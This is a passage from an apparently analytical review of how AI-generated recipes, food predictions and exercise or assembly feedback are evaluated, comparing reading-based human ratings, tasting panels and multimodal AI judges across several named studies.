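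These results are good evidence that the new training reduced faults that cooks can see on the page. Cooks can tell that a carbonara recipe without eggs is wrong without making it. But timing errors rose from three in the standard version to seven in the new one. The authors consider these less severe than the errors that the new training removed. That may be right, but it depends on the dish, because five extra minutes will do little to a stew but can ruin pasta. Making a few of the recipes would have shown how much the timing errors mattered. The authors acknowledge that their human evaluation was small and used a convenience sample.

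The second study, *Cooking Up Creativity* (Mizrahi, Shani and colleagues, 2025), had more raters and gave them less to read. The team built a system that invents dishes by merging two existing recipes. It combined broccoli salad and burritos, for example, into a tortilla filled with cheese, broccoli, strawberries and pistachios. The team compared the system's recipes with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and recruited 48 people through Prolific to rate 300 recipes for value and novelty, with five people rating each one. The paper calls the raters cooking experts, but the screening covered how often they cooked, how comfortable they were adjusting recipes, and whether they could judge creative work, so "experienced home cooks" would be a safer description.

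To make the task easier, the team showed raters a short summary of each recipe, written by GPT-4o, and let them open the full recipe. Raters who read only the summary could not notice a missing step or an absurd oven temperature in the full recipe. A program had already partly screened for taste by removing ingredients that shared too few flavour molecules with the others.

| Task | Recipes rated as valuable: new system | Recipes rated as valuable: GPT-4o |
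|---|---|---|
| Combine two given dishes | 80% | 82% |
| Invent any creative recipe | 85% | 98% |

Among the recipes that passed this test, raters found the new system's clearly more novel. Reading a recipe is a reasonable way to judge its novelty, since people can report whether a combination of ingredients surprises them, but it is a much weaker way to judge its value. An experienced cook can often predict how an ordinary lasagne will turn out by remembering other lasagnes, but few people have tried hot strawberries with broccoli. The more novel a dish is, the less the rater's experience helps. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that most of their recipes are coherent and feasible. The ratings are better evidence of coherence than of feasibility, because nobody reports having cooked any of the dishes or served them to a tasting panel.

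### How long a rating takes

Low pay for slow work can discourage raters from checking advice, even when they've been told to. Most of the comparisons from Anthropic's main group of raters came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which paid them per task. The researchers noted that this encouraged quicker conversations, and that they could get very high-quality work more easily on platforms such as Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. They raised the rates for slower tasks and tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, but a rater who stopped to look up how dogs and cats get along would still have earned less per hour than one who didn't. OpenAI's raters saw a running total of their time on the screen and had a button for skipping a task.

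We can estimate the average time Chang and colleagues' raters spent on each judgement from their pay. At $28 an hour, the roughly $3,600 spent on raters pays for about 129 hours. Three raters judging 200 sets of instructions makes 600 judgements, so if the money paid only for those, each took just under 13 minutes. If it also covered the 300 judgements collected in early trials, the average falls to between eight and nine minutes. Any fees to the recruiting platform would reduce it further.

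| Study | What one rating covered | Time per rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | One set of instructions, compared with a reference answer | About 13 minutes at most on average; the form stayed locked for the first 90 seconds |
| Ottoborgo and colleagues | Two recipes, compared on four aspects and checked for errors | A little under 5 minutes on average, from the 5 hours the team estimated for all 64 pairs |
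| Mizrahi and colleagues | One recipe, usually as a summary, with eight questions | The team excluded anyone who averaged under 45 seconds |

The reference answers in Chang and colleagues' test average fewer than a hundred words, so in thirteen minutes a rater could have read both versions twice and looked something up. Forty-five seconds is much less time, but it was the minimum for keeping someone's ratings, and most people presumably took longer.

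None of these times would be enough to cook much. One of Chang and colleagues' examples is a recipe for spiced nuts in a slow cooker. The cooker preheats for at least 15 minutes, then the nuts cook for 15 minutes on high and two to three hours on low. That takes at least two and a half hours before the nuts start to cool, almost 12 times the average time for a rating. At the same hourly rate, trying the recipe once would cost $70 in wages, although the cook would be free for most of that time. Chang and colleagues do not say whether the recipe was among the 200 items that people rated, but the comparison would be similar for many recipes.

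Other procedures in the collection would take far longer to try. A Bolivian pork stew that simmers for about two hours is manageable, but a procedure for selling a share in an apartment includes a 30-day wait for the co-owners to respond. Another sets out a daily routine for preventing leg ulcers, and it might take years to see whether it works. Even with an unlimited budget, researchers would have to let raters judge such advice by reading it, or find people who had already followed it.

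### Counting who read and who tried

The three studies above can be compared with *Tips From the Top*, in which people received tips from earlier players and then played the same games.

| Study | Who judged | How they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Three lay people with training in the task | By reading |
| Ottoborgo and colleagues | Three people with cooking experience, two of them professionals | By reading |
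| Mizrahi and colleagues | 48 people screened for cooking experience | By reading, mostly summaries |
| *Tips From the Top* | People who received the tips | By following them, while researchers recorded the scores |

People carried out the advice in only one of the four studies. That study tested human players' advice about short games, which is unusually quick to try because each game produces a score within minutes. In the other three, which studied AI advice, everyone judged it by reading. The readers were lay people in one study and people with relevant experience in two. This count excludes OpenAI's and Anthropic's large rating projects, which also relied on reading, because they covered requests of every kind.

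The pattern is informative because Chang's and Ottoborgo's teams both set out to improve instructions that people could use. Ottoborgo's team had two professional cooks available and still relied on reading, so a shortage of experts can't fully explain the pattern. Time, cost and safety are more likely reasons.

Four studies are too few to provide a rate, however, and they are not a random sample. They are included because they describe how people judged the advice, and three of them cover food. The count leaves out medical studies, which have their own ways of following up with patients, and any testing that companies haven't published. It also depends on what researchers chose to record. For example, one of Anthropic's raters might have asked how to fix a frozen phone, restarted it as the first answer suggested, and chosen that answer because it worked, but the data would show only which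 answer the rater picked.

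## Can a model tell how a dish will turn out?

In the studies above, people compared AI recipes by reading them, so nobody could check their verdicts against a meal. Food companies routinely pay panels to taste and rate products, and some of these ratings are open to researchers. Researchers can use them to test how often a model predicts a panel's ratings correctly.

### Brownies that nobody baked

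An early study, *The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies* (Torrico, 2025), involved no actual tasting. Torrico gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fifteen brownie formulas and asked it to pretend to taste each brownie, describe it and score it out of 10. The first formula was a standard one that ChatGPT had recommended, with 30% chocolate, 25% butter, 20% sugar, 15% flour and 10% eggs. Torrico then changed the proportions, swapped in ordinary substitutes such as olive oil, and finally tried some very odd ones.

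| Brownie | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard formula | 9.5 |
| Citric acid in place of the sugar | 9.5 |
| Worm meal in place of the eggs | 9.0 |
| Fish oil in place of the butter | 8.5 |
| All three of these swaps, with corn starch for flour | 8.5 |

All fifteen scores fell between 8.5 and 9.5. Nobody baked the brownies, but the score for the second one is surely wrong, because it would be one-fifth citric acid by weight, roughly four times the concentration in lemon juice.

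The set-up partly explains this. Torrico's first prompt told the model to describe the taste without mentioning the ingredients, and the second asked for a score based on that description, not the formula. The scores therefore measure how appetising the descriptions were. Torrico suggests that the descriptions were so positive because most writing about food is positive. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and a newer one that was shown the formula while scoring might well give a lower score because of the acid.

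### Losing to the nutrition label

*What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?* (Thomas, Yee and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with tasters' ratings from NECTAR, an initiative that collects ratings of plant-based foods. At least 100 American omnivores had rated each product. The researchers gave six models the ingredients and nutrition facts of two similar products and asked which one the tasters had found, for example, saltier, juicier or more satisfying. In each of the 495 pairs they used, the difference between the two products' ratings was statistically significant.

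The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, chose correctly 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple rule based on the nutrition label got 67%. It predicts that the product with more sodium for its weight is saltier, the one with more sugar sweeter, the one with more fat greasier and juicier, and the one with more protein meatier. For overall satisfaction, the rule averages fat and sodium.

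The rule beat o1-preview on overall satisfaction by 73% to 64%, and on sweetness by 75% to 64%. But it scored only 48% on meatiness, where o1-preview got 66%. Protein is evidently a poor guide to whether something tastes like meat, and the model may have used better clues from the ingredients. Both did better on the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps in overall satisfaction, where the model got 81% and the rule 86%.

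The same team also asked models which dishes people would choose from an imaginary restaurant's menu. Nobody ate the food, so people chose based only on the menu's wording. The best model on this test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 73%, compared with 61% on the tastings. This fits the idea that models are better at predicting how people react to a description than how they react to the food. It is only weak evidence, though, because the two tests used different dishes and o1-preview did worse on the menu, at 56%, than on the tastings.

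### TasteBench

*TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with the same first author but an otherwise different team. It draws on more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based foods in 24 categories, including burgers, nuggets, milk and cheddar. Tasters had rated how similar each product was to the animal product it imitates. The model had to predict which of two products in the same category had the higher average rating. The 935 pairs include products that the panel could barely tell apart, so the scores can't be compared directly with those from the earlier 495 pairs.

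The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5, an open model. They told each model that it was an expert food scientist and could answer only "1" or "2". They tried every combination of ingredient list, nutrition facts and photograph.

| What the model received | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | 60.7% | 58.8% |
| Nutrition facts | 59.2% | 58.7% |
| Photograph | 58.9% | 57.2% |
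| Ingredients and nutrition facts | 62.2% | 60.4% |
| Nutrition facts and photograph | 61.0% | 57.3% |
| Ingredients and photograph | 65.4% | 63.0% |
| All three | 62.5% | 60.3% |

The models did better than guessing at predicting how closely a food would resemble the real thing when eaten, even when they had only one input, such as a photograph. Both models did best with ingredients and a photograph, and slightly worse when they also had the nutrition facts. But the margins of error overlap, so this is not strong evidence that nutrition facts make the predictions worse.

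Gemini's 65.4% probably slightly overstates its accuracy, because it is the best result from seven combinations and the researchers chose it using the same pairs they used to calculate the score. When they later ran the same prompt again, accuracy fell only to 63.9%, but about 29% of the model's choices changed. Someone comparing just two recipes relies on a single choice, and would be wise to ask more than once.

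A model might also do well by recognising a brand and remembering its reputation. Gemini identified a specific product in its written reasoning for 12.5% of pairs, but it was not significantly more accurate on those pairs. Telling it to ignore brands lowered its accuracy by only half a percentage point. These checks can't rule out that Gemini used brand knowledge without mentioning it.

The highest score in the study, 68.3%, came from combining Gemini with a statistical model trained on the panel's verdicts on other products. The statistical model scored 61.0% by itself. The combination is the "best model" in the paper's headline comparison with human tasters, so that model had already learned from thousands of tastings.

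### Matching one taster and matching a panel

In that comparison, the combined model scored 66.1% and the median taster scored 65.0%. The researchers used 627 tasters, each of whom had rated some of the products in a category. They checked how often each taster's ordering of two products matched the average ratings of all the other tasters. To make this fair, they limited the combined model to pairs of products that tasters had rated together, which lowered its score from 68.3% to 66.1%.

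The paper doesn't report a score on the fairer set for Gemini alone. Gemini's 65.4% is slightly above the median taster's score, but it covers all 935 pairs. If Gemini's score also fell by two points on the fairer set, it would be slightly below the median taster's.

| Comparison | Match |
|---|---|
| One taster with another taster | 54.7% |
| The median taster with the rest of the panel | 65.0% |
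| The combined model with the panel, on the same kind of pairs | 66.1% |
| Three tasters together with the panel | 68.5% |
| Five tasters together with the panel | 72.5% |
| Approximate ceiling | 82.5% |

Matching one taster is a modest achievement, because one person's opinion of a product is a poor guide to what others will think. Two tasters ranked a pair of products in the same order only 54.7% of the time. Their agreement as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.077. Tasters can disagree because one dislikes smoky flavours, another has just had coffee, or a third doesn't mind a rubbery sausage.

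Averaging many ratings cancels out much of this, so a panel can be fairly reliable even though its members hardly agree. The researchers measured this reliability by splitting the panel in half and comparing the two halves' rankings. The result, 0.825, is their estimate of the best score any model could be expected to reach, since a higher score would require predicting chance effects of who was on the panel.

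A taster and a model with the same score can also make different kinds of error. Tasters' mistakes are largely independent, so adding more tasters brings the group closer to the panel. Asking a model more times evens out random variation in its answers, but not an error that it repeats every time. If its answers all assume that more fat always makes a burger more like beef, averaging a hundred of them won't remove that error.

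The combined model ordered 83% of the pairs of plant-based milks correctly, but placed the milk that the panel found most realistic ninth out of 18. It ranked the most realistic mozzarella last out of eight. Across all 24 categories, it put the panel's top product first in seven, while guessing would do so in about three. The model could help a company discard weak candidates, but a company that made only the model's first choice would usually miss the panel's top product.

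An AI judge that reproduced the panel's ranking perfectly would still agree with a typical taster on only about 65% of pairs. Many studies compare AI judges with one human rater at a time. By that test, this judge might seem mediocre, and one that shared the rater's peculiar tastes would look better. All the tasters were untrained consumers in two American cities, and the researchers have not yet tested food scientists, who might predict the panel's ratings better than either.

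### From labels to recipes

Ranking products by their labels is easier in one respect than judging a recipe. A factory makes every packet in much the same way, so the panel eats the food that the label describes. How a recipe turns out also depends on the cook, as with the loaf of bread, so a model judging the method has to allow for variation in the cooking as well as for the ingredients.

But labels list ingredients in order of weight, usually without exact amounts, and leave out how the factory gave pea protein the texture of chicken. The products are also finished foods that companies thought good enough to sell, so the differences between them may be small. Recipes include quantities and steps, and some contain mistakes as large as the citric acid in the brownie. A model that can barely rank two vegan sausages might still spot those mistakes easily. TasteBench didn't show the models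 any methods, so its scores don't measure how well a model judges them.

Thomas, Yee and colleagues did test models on complete recipes. They took 500 pairs from Food.com with similar ingredients but significantly different average ratings, and asked models which recipe users preferred. Since the ingredients overlapped, the models had to rely partly on quantities and instructions. The best model, GPT-4o, was right on 64% of all pairs and about 85% of the quarter with the widest gaps in ratings. Accuracy was similar on 58 pairs published on another site after the models' release, so the models weren't simply remembering the ratings.

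This test is closer to the bread example than TasteBench is, but online ratings are much less controlled than a tasting. Users may have changed the recipe, made it badly, or rated it without making it. The models were also more likely than the users to pick a meat dish over a vegetarian one, and they did worst when both dishes were vegetarian. A judge with this bias would mark down a good lentil stew for having no meat.

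### Guessing from a photograph

*FoodSense* (Ishraq, Aarushi and colleagues, 2026) asked 8,382 participants to rate the likely taste, smell, texture and sound of food in photographs from the review site Yelp, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". Participants also described each quality in a word or two, such as "crispy" or "smoky". The study collected 66,842 sets of ratings for 2,987 photographs. Nobody tasted the food, so a model that predicted these ratings perfectly would be predicting what people expect.

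Participants could answer that they couldn't tell from the picture, but they gave a rating more than 92% of the time, even for sound. They did not agree much, however. On a scale where 1 means complete consistency, the reliability of a single person's ratings ranged from 0.10 for sound to 0.19 for smell. Averaging about 21 people per photograph raised it to between 0.70 and 0.83. As with TasteBench, only the average was reliable enough to use as a target.

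The researchers then trained Gemma 3, an open Google model, on the ratings and on written explanations of them. On 438 new photographs, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with people's mean ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best model without this training reached 0.25. Most of the variation between dishes remained unexplained even after training.

Some models looked better on another measure, the average distance between the predicted and actual rating. For sound, two of them were off by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while the trained model was off by almost 0.6. They did this by giving nearly every dish a score near the middle, where most of the human averages were. A judge that gives every recipe 3.7 out of 5 may rarely be far off, but it can't help anyone choose between two recipes. Ishraq and colleagues therefore recommend correlation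 as the more informative measure.

Another problem is that the survey asked how good the sound would be, but the researchers interpret low predictions as quiet foods and high ones as loud foods. In their example, the trained model describes a plate of steak and rice as relatively quiet and gives its sound 2.5, while people had given it 4.1. A quiet dish can still sound pleasant, so part of the gap may come from the model rating loudness instead of how good the dish would sound.

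### Burgers that people ate

In one recent study, people cooked and ate burgers that an AI had designed. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*, Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026) trained a model on 2,216 burger recipes from Food.com. The model, which was not a chatbot, learned which of 146 ingredients tend to appear together and in what amounts, then generated a million new combinations. The researchers selected five of these, two for deliciousness, two for low environmental impact and one for nutrition.

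The model could not taste food, so the researchers used popularity as a stand-in for deliciousness. For the two "delicious" burgers, they excluded combinations too similar to existing recipes and chose the one the model generated most often. This is a kind of judgment about taste, because it assumes that people like combinations similar to what many others already cook.

The output contained only ingredients and weights. An executive chef decided how to prepare, cook and assemble each burger, and other chefs followed those instructions. In a blind tasting at a San Francisco restaurant, 101 people rated the five burgers and a bought Big Mac on a seven-point scale.

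| Burger | Result compared with the Big Mac |
|---|---|
| Delicious 1 | Better flavour (5.8 against 5.4); no significant difference in overall liking or texture |
| Delicious 2 | Better liking (5.7 against 5.3) and flavour (5.8 against 5.4); no significant difference in texture |
| Sustainable 1, mushroom | Worse on all three; liking 4.8 |
| Sustainable 2, mushroom and beef | No significant difference |
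| Nutritious, bean | Much worse on all three; liking 3.8 |

The two burgers the researchers chose for popularity did best, so popularity seems somewhat useful as a guide to taste. But there were only five burgers, and the winning margins were only 0.4 points. The researchers also made 15 such comparisons without adjusting for the number, which makes it more likely that some small differences arose by chance.

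It is also unclear how much the model's ingredient lists contributed to the ratings. Chefs cooked its burgers for the tasting, while the Big Mac was bought. The study did not include a human-designed burger cooked by the same chefs with the same care. A good chef can make a good burger from a mediocre list of ingredients, for instance by browning the mushrooms properly, so the ratings would have reflected the cooking too. The result shows that professionals could make good burgers from the model's lists, but a home cook would have to work out the method.

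The tasting revealed problems with the bean burger that its nutrition and environmental scores didn't show. It had nearly twice the Big Mac's nutrition score and about a sixth of its environmental impact, but 51% of tasters called it dry and 42% grainy, compared with 18% and 7% for the Big Mac. The researchers acknowledge that their model ignores processing and cooking, which affect texture. Their results don't support their conclusion that the model can greatly reduce environmental impact without compromising taste. The mushroom burger had a tiny impact but scored worse than the Big Mac, and the burger that matched the Big Mac's ratings had a slightly higher impact.

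### A score for practicality

Many recipe studies include no tasting. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation* (Vij, Liu and colleagues, 2025), small language models wrote recipes, some of which had to avoid common allergens. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 500 recipes from each model on a scale of 1 to 5 for six qualities, including clarity, completeness and practicality (defined as "feasibility of execution"). The researchers report no human ratings for comparison, and nobody cooked the recipes.

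When the prompt asked for allergen substitutions, average practicality scores ranged from 2.04 to 2.71. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had the highest score before the team gave it extra training on recipes and the lowest afterwards. For two other models, the extra training raised the scores for clarity and completeness but lowered practicality by about 0.2. This suggests that the judge didn't base all six scores on one general impression. But the researchers describe the judge as "quite stochastic", meaning that its scores vary from run to run. They don't report by how much, so a difference of 0.2 may mean very little.

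For one of the sample recipes, the small model SmolLM-1.7B had to make cottage cheese waffles without milk, eggs or fish. Its recipe keeps the cottage cheese in the title, suggests greasing the baking sheets with butter, and gives the oven temperature as 400°F, "around room temperature". A reader can tell without cooking it that the recipe won't work. The paper reports only averages, so we can't tell how the judge scored this recipe, but the model still got middling average scores for practicality, 2.48 before the extra training and 2.28 after it.

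For recipes this poor, an AI judge's practicality score can reasonably be read as a measure of whether the instructions make sense. That is useful for comparing models that often write nonsense. The score is much harder to interpret when every recipe is coherent, as those from current chatbots usually are. A 4 might then mean that the steps are in a sensible order, that a beginner could carry them out, or that the dish would be worth eating. The order of the steps can mostly be judged from the text, but the other two depend on the cook and the result. We can't know whether higher-scoring recipes are more likely to produce a good meal until someone cooks a sample that scored 2 and a sample that scored 4.

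## Does video let a model judge exercise technique and manual work?

A video could show a multimodal judge some of what a baker would see in the beginner's kitchen, though it leaves out much of what the person being filmed feels. Researchers have tested models on recordings of people exercising, cooking, repairing bikes and assembling toys. The models usually did better than guessing, but people scored higher on the tests that also measured human performance.

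### From a recording to a verdict

Most multimodal judges receive a video as still frames rather than continuous footage. Software picks the frames, usually at equal intervals, and passes them to the model with a prompt. The prompt contains a question, such as whether the person is keeping their back straight, or a list of faults to check for. The model then returns a yes or no, a score, or a written comment.

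The judge misses anything that happens between two frames, and the gaps can be long. Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues (2025), in *ProMQA-Assembly*, took 20 frames from recordings that averaged about two minutes, so the models received one frame about every six seconds. *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025), which used Google's Gemini to check answers about videos, warns that Gemini may misjudge some answers because it processes only one frame per second. Someone's knees can fall inward at the bottom of a squat and recover in less than a second.

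Sending more frames helps only up to a point. *ExAct* (Yi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested the open model LLaVA-Video on short clips of skilled activities. The model answered 39% of questions correctly with 8 frames and 42% with 32, but only 31% with 64, perhaps because most models at the time were not built for long series of frames. Models can also make poor use of the frames they receive. In *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30% on a task called temporal frame retrieval, where guessing would give 25% and people scored 44%. It did much better at predicting what would happen next, scoring 70% against 80% for people.

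Cameras also miss whatever is out of view. A side view of a squat shows how far the knees travel forward, but it doesn't show well whether they fall inward. Hasegawa and colleagues point out that sugar melts and becomes invisible during cooking, so the latest frames may not show whether the cook has added it. A second camera or an earlier frame can solve some of these problems.

An ordinary camera does not directly record force, resistance, heat, smell, pain or effort, though it may record signs of them. Steam suggests a pan is hot, and a grimace suggests pain. But a loose screw can look like a tight one, and two people's squats can look identical even if one person finds them easy and the other is close to exhaustion. More footage would not help in such cases, but a judge could ask the person doing the task, who would know the difference, or use a reading from another instrument, such as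 a thermometer.

### Checking exercise form

*Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of general-purpose models on exercise form. It covers Gemini 3.1 Pro and two large open models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, each in a standard version and one that reasons before answering. Sword Health, a digital physiotherapy company that employs three of the four authors, funded the work.

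Three of the five datasets cover exercise. In one, the models answered questions about still images from the Functional Movement Screen, a standard set of exercises for assessing how people move. In another, they watched a video and decided whether the person followed one guideline, such as keeping the back straight. In the third, they checked videos of squats and overhead presses for two faults each. The team measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy across the possible answers, so a model that calls every exercise correct scores no better than guessing, even if most people in the videos are doing well.

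| Task | Guessing | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about still images | 43% | 60% | 47% |
| Videos, one guideline at a time | 50% | 52% | 57% |
| Videos of squats and presses, checked for faults | 50% | 56% | 56% |

Gemini was clearly better than guessing on still images, but most of that advantage disappeared on video. On the other two datasets, the models scored dives and figure skating. For diving, the correlation between the models' scores and the human judges' ranged from 0.06 for Gemini to 0.26 for InternVL3.5.

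Movement researchers often represent a person as a skeleton, a set of points for the joints connected by lines. Monte e Freitas and colleagues tried drawing the skeleton over the video, and replacing the video with a skeleton on a white background. Drawing it over the guideline videos raised Gemini's accuracy from 52% to 58%, but cropping the frames around the person raised it to 60%. Skeletons rarely helped the open models. With the skeleton alone, the correlations for diving and skating fell close to zero.

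These results suggest that finding the joints was not the main difficulty, although another model had estimated the skeletons and may have made mistakes. The models may need measurements more than another picture. *BoT-Feedback* (2026) argues that models give generic and sometimes physically implausible advice because they work directly from appearance, while expert coaches reason about joints, posture and how the body moves. Its proposed method compares measurements of the student's and an expert's movements before writing advice.

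More elaborate prompts didn't reliably help either. Monte e Freitas and colleagues told the models to examine the frames closely, describe them before answering, or reason in fixed stages, and also tried adding descriptions of good or bad form. Solved examples helped most models with still images and improved the skating scores, but lowered Gemini's accuracy on the guideline videos from 52% to 46%.

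The models also tended to call incorrect exercises correct, and some of their written reasoning suggests why. One model's reasoning included "The person is in a squat, so the trunk is likely parallel", which describes how a squat should look and not necessarily what this person did. The mistake resembles the overshadowing that Collins and Thorne described, in which a familiar pattern leads a model to miss an unusual detail. The prompt's wording also changed how often the models judged an exercise correct. Results differed depending on whether the prompt described a trunk parallel to the calf as good form or a trunk that isn't parallel as a fault, although both give the same information.

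To reduce these biases, the team showed the models two performances and asked which was better, since a model can't answer that just by knowing roughly what a squat looks like. Gemini chose correctly in 80% of pairs of still images, but in only 51% to 52% of pairs of exercise videos. It got 62% on dives and 59% on skating. In both sports, the models were much more accurate when human judges had given the two performances very different scores, so they could recognise large differences in quality.

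Newer models are only somewhat better. In *X-AQA*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested several on 7,101 items covering sport, fitness, rehabilitation and manual skills such as surgical stitching. For questions that required choosing a category, such as whether an exercise contained a particular fault, they measured the models' agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the larger part of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.25, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both reached 0.21.

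Ding and colleagues also trained a small open model on about 40,000 examples. On datasets represented in its training, the correlation between its scores and human scores rose from about 0.2 to 0.61, compared with 0.47 for GPT-6.1 Sol. On unfamiliar datasets, its correlation was only 0.24, compared with 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Explicit criteria raised its score for choosing categories on unfamiliar material from 0.47, about what random answers would get, to 0.56.

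Several systems built to score dives reach correlations of about 0.96 with human judges. A diving video therefore contains nearly all the information needed to predict the score, so missing visual information cannot explain poor results from general models. But diving judges score only what they can see, while a physiotherapist choosing an exercise for a sore knee also needs to know what hurts.

### What experienced people see

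Yi and colleagues compared models with experts and non-experts. Their test, ExAct, has 3,521 multiple-choice questions about clips of 11 activities, including basketball, cooking, bike repair and piano. Experts had commented on the original recordings, and GPT-4o turned each comment into a question by adding four wrong alternatives, such as "grip is too tight" where the expert had said "elbow is too low". The team removed questions that models could often answer without the video, and experts checked the rest.

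| Activity | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activities | 82% | 62% | 45% | 44% |
| Cooking | 80% | 67% | 46% | 52% |
| Bike repair | 81% | 55% | 53% | 52% |
| Music | 80% | 59% | 34% | 42% |

Guessing would give a score of 20%. The experts, who were coaches and professionals with more than ten years of experience, scored 20 percentage points higher overall than the non-experts. This is stronger evidence that experience helps people judge what they see than the mixed results from gymnastics judges. But it doesn't separate the effect of doing a task from the effect of teaching it, and the test favours experts because the right answers came from other experts' comments.

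In bike repair, GPT-4o was only two points behind the non-experts, so its opinion might have been about as useful as that of a friend with no professional training. It did worst in music, where it had 32 still frames and apparently no sound. Both models in the table date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

In *StreamCoach*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a system that watches video of basketball, football and climbing and gives coaching comments during the action. In training, an AI judge compared each comment with a reference comment. It scored whether the two addressed the same detail, agreed on whether that detail was good or bad, and recommended a similar correction. The judge received only the two texts, not the video.

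The judge in *AIDE* (2026) similarly compared two pieces of coaching advice with a reference. It chose the one that identified the described faults more accurately, then the more specific one. Neither project's judge measured whether the athlete improved. If the reference left out a real fault, advice about that fault would earn no credit for accuracy. Several models also split up, timed and rewrote the experts' original comments to produce Liang and colleagues' references. Experienced athletes checked a tenth of the recordings and found a 6.2% rate of unsupported content.

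### Finding mistakes in assembly and cooking

Toy assembly should be relatively easy to judge on video because the parts are rigid and stay visible. Hasegawa and colleagues used 227 recordings of people assembling take-apart toys, sometimes with mistakes. The models had to answer 646 questions that the person might ask partway through, such as "Did I miss any steps so far?", using the instructions and the recording up to that point. GPT-4o marked each answer as wrong, partly right or right, and the team converted the marks to a score out of 100.

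| Question | GPT-5 without video | GPT-5 with video |
|---|---|---|
| Did I miss any steps? | 63.1 | 65.9 |
| Did I do the steps in the right order? | 65.0 | 72.5 |
| Have I made any other mistakes? | 33.3 | 48.0 |
| Is this part in the right place? | 29.2 | 55.7 |
| All questions | 47.1 | 58.0 |

The scores without video show how well a model does with only the question and the instructions. Adding video helped most with the position of parts, which a single frame may show clearly. It hardly helped with missed steps, where the model has to keep track of everything the person has done. Three people scored 70.7 overall, but they answered only 20 questions, so that figure is rough.

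Letting a model re-examine the video can help. Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues (2025), in *TAMA*, gave models tools to request frames from any part of the recording, change the camera angle and zoom in. The models could also consult the instructions and a picture of the finished toy. GPT-5's score on the same test rose from 58.7 to 67.0, but the score of InternVL3, an open model, fell from 50.5 to 46.3. The team ran each experiment only once.

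In one of the TAMA examples, someone who has correctly attached a toy's body to its chassis asks what they should have done differently. With the three simpler methods, GPT-5 told them to use a screw, but with the tools, it zoomed in several times and concluded that the step was correct. A false alarm like this could lead a beginner to take apart something they had done properly. The question assumed there was a mistake, which may have encouraged GPT-5 to find one, much as the wording of guidelines affected verdicts on exercise.

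Cooking is harder to follow on video. ProMQA, the Hasegawa group's earlier test, has 401 questions about recordings from CaptainCook4D, a collection in which people follow 24 recipes and sometimes make mistakes. The recordings average six and a half minutes, and ingredients change shape or disappear as the cook works. The cook also cannot undo some steps, so a warning about too much salt is of little use once the salt is in the dough, whereas someone who attaches the wrong wheel to a toy can remove it.

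A useful kitchen assistant would therefore have to notice the mistake as it happens, or just before. Liang and colleagues describe GuideMe, a recent test of whether models can give the next instruction, detect errors and offer corrections during live tasks in several domains. Accuracy on a finished recording is weak evidence that a model could do this in time.

### Judging answers to people at work

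AI and human judges can rank practical advice in the same order without anyone trying the advice. *Teaching LLMs to See and Guide* (Qorbani, Paynabar and Moghaddam, 2025) used recordings of people wearing augmented-reality headsets while an instructor guided them through tasks such as assembling a computer or making coffee. GPT-4o answered each of 625 questions the wearers had asked four times, with a different amount of information each time.

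The first version of the assistant knew the task, roughly how long it took, and the earlier conversation. The second also had a list of the usual steps, the third had the current step, and the fourth had a record of hand actions such as "grab screw". An AI judge and human raters then scored the answers from 0 to 5. Both ranked the four versions in the same order, with the best-informed one first. Both gave it an average of 4.4, while the least-informed version averaged 2.7 from the AI judge and 3.5 from the humans.

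Qorbani and colleagues call the raters expert annotators but don't say whether the raters had performed the tasks, and nobody tried out the answers. The AI judge didn't watch the recordings. It read text labels for the task, the current step and the hand actions, along with the real instructor's reply. Its instructions were to give answers full marks for relevance if they made full use of this context, including the hand actions. This favoured the fourth version, the only one that had received the hand actions.

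The team reports 83.7% agreement between the AI and human judges on which answer was best. However, the human scores put the fourth version first or joint first on 81.4% of questions. If sharing a joint winner counted as agreement, an AI judge that always chose the fourth version would have agreed with the humans 81.4% of the time without reading any answers. The result supports using the AI judge to rank versions of an assistant, but it is weak evidence that the judge can tell which answer to a particular question is best.

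The researchers also measured how close the answers were in meaning to the real instructor's replies, and all four versions scored about the same. Qorbani and colleagues consider this measure too crude to detect the improvements. They may be right, since two good answers can use different words. But the instructor's replies were the closest thing in the study to advice that somebody had used.

### Following advice and getting good advice

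Most of these tests measure how well a person did something, but some measure only whether the person followed an instruction. For its guideline videos, *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* prompts the model to determine whether the person is "correctly following this instruction", without asking whether the instruction is sound. A model with a perfect score would therefore also mark a person as correct for following a bad guideline.

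Suppose a woman with a sore knee asks a chatbot for an exercise, and it tells her to do 30 squats a day with her back straight and her heels on the floor. She films herself for a month, and a multimodal judge correctly finds that she did every squat as instructed. That finding doesn't show whether the advice was good. The footage could look the same whether her knee is getting worse because squats are the wrong exercise for it, getting better because of the squats, or getting better because it would have healed anyway.

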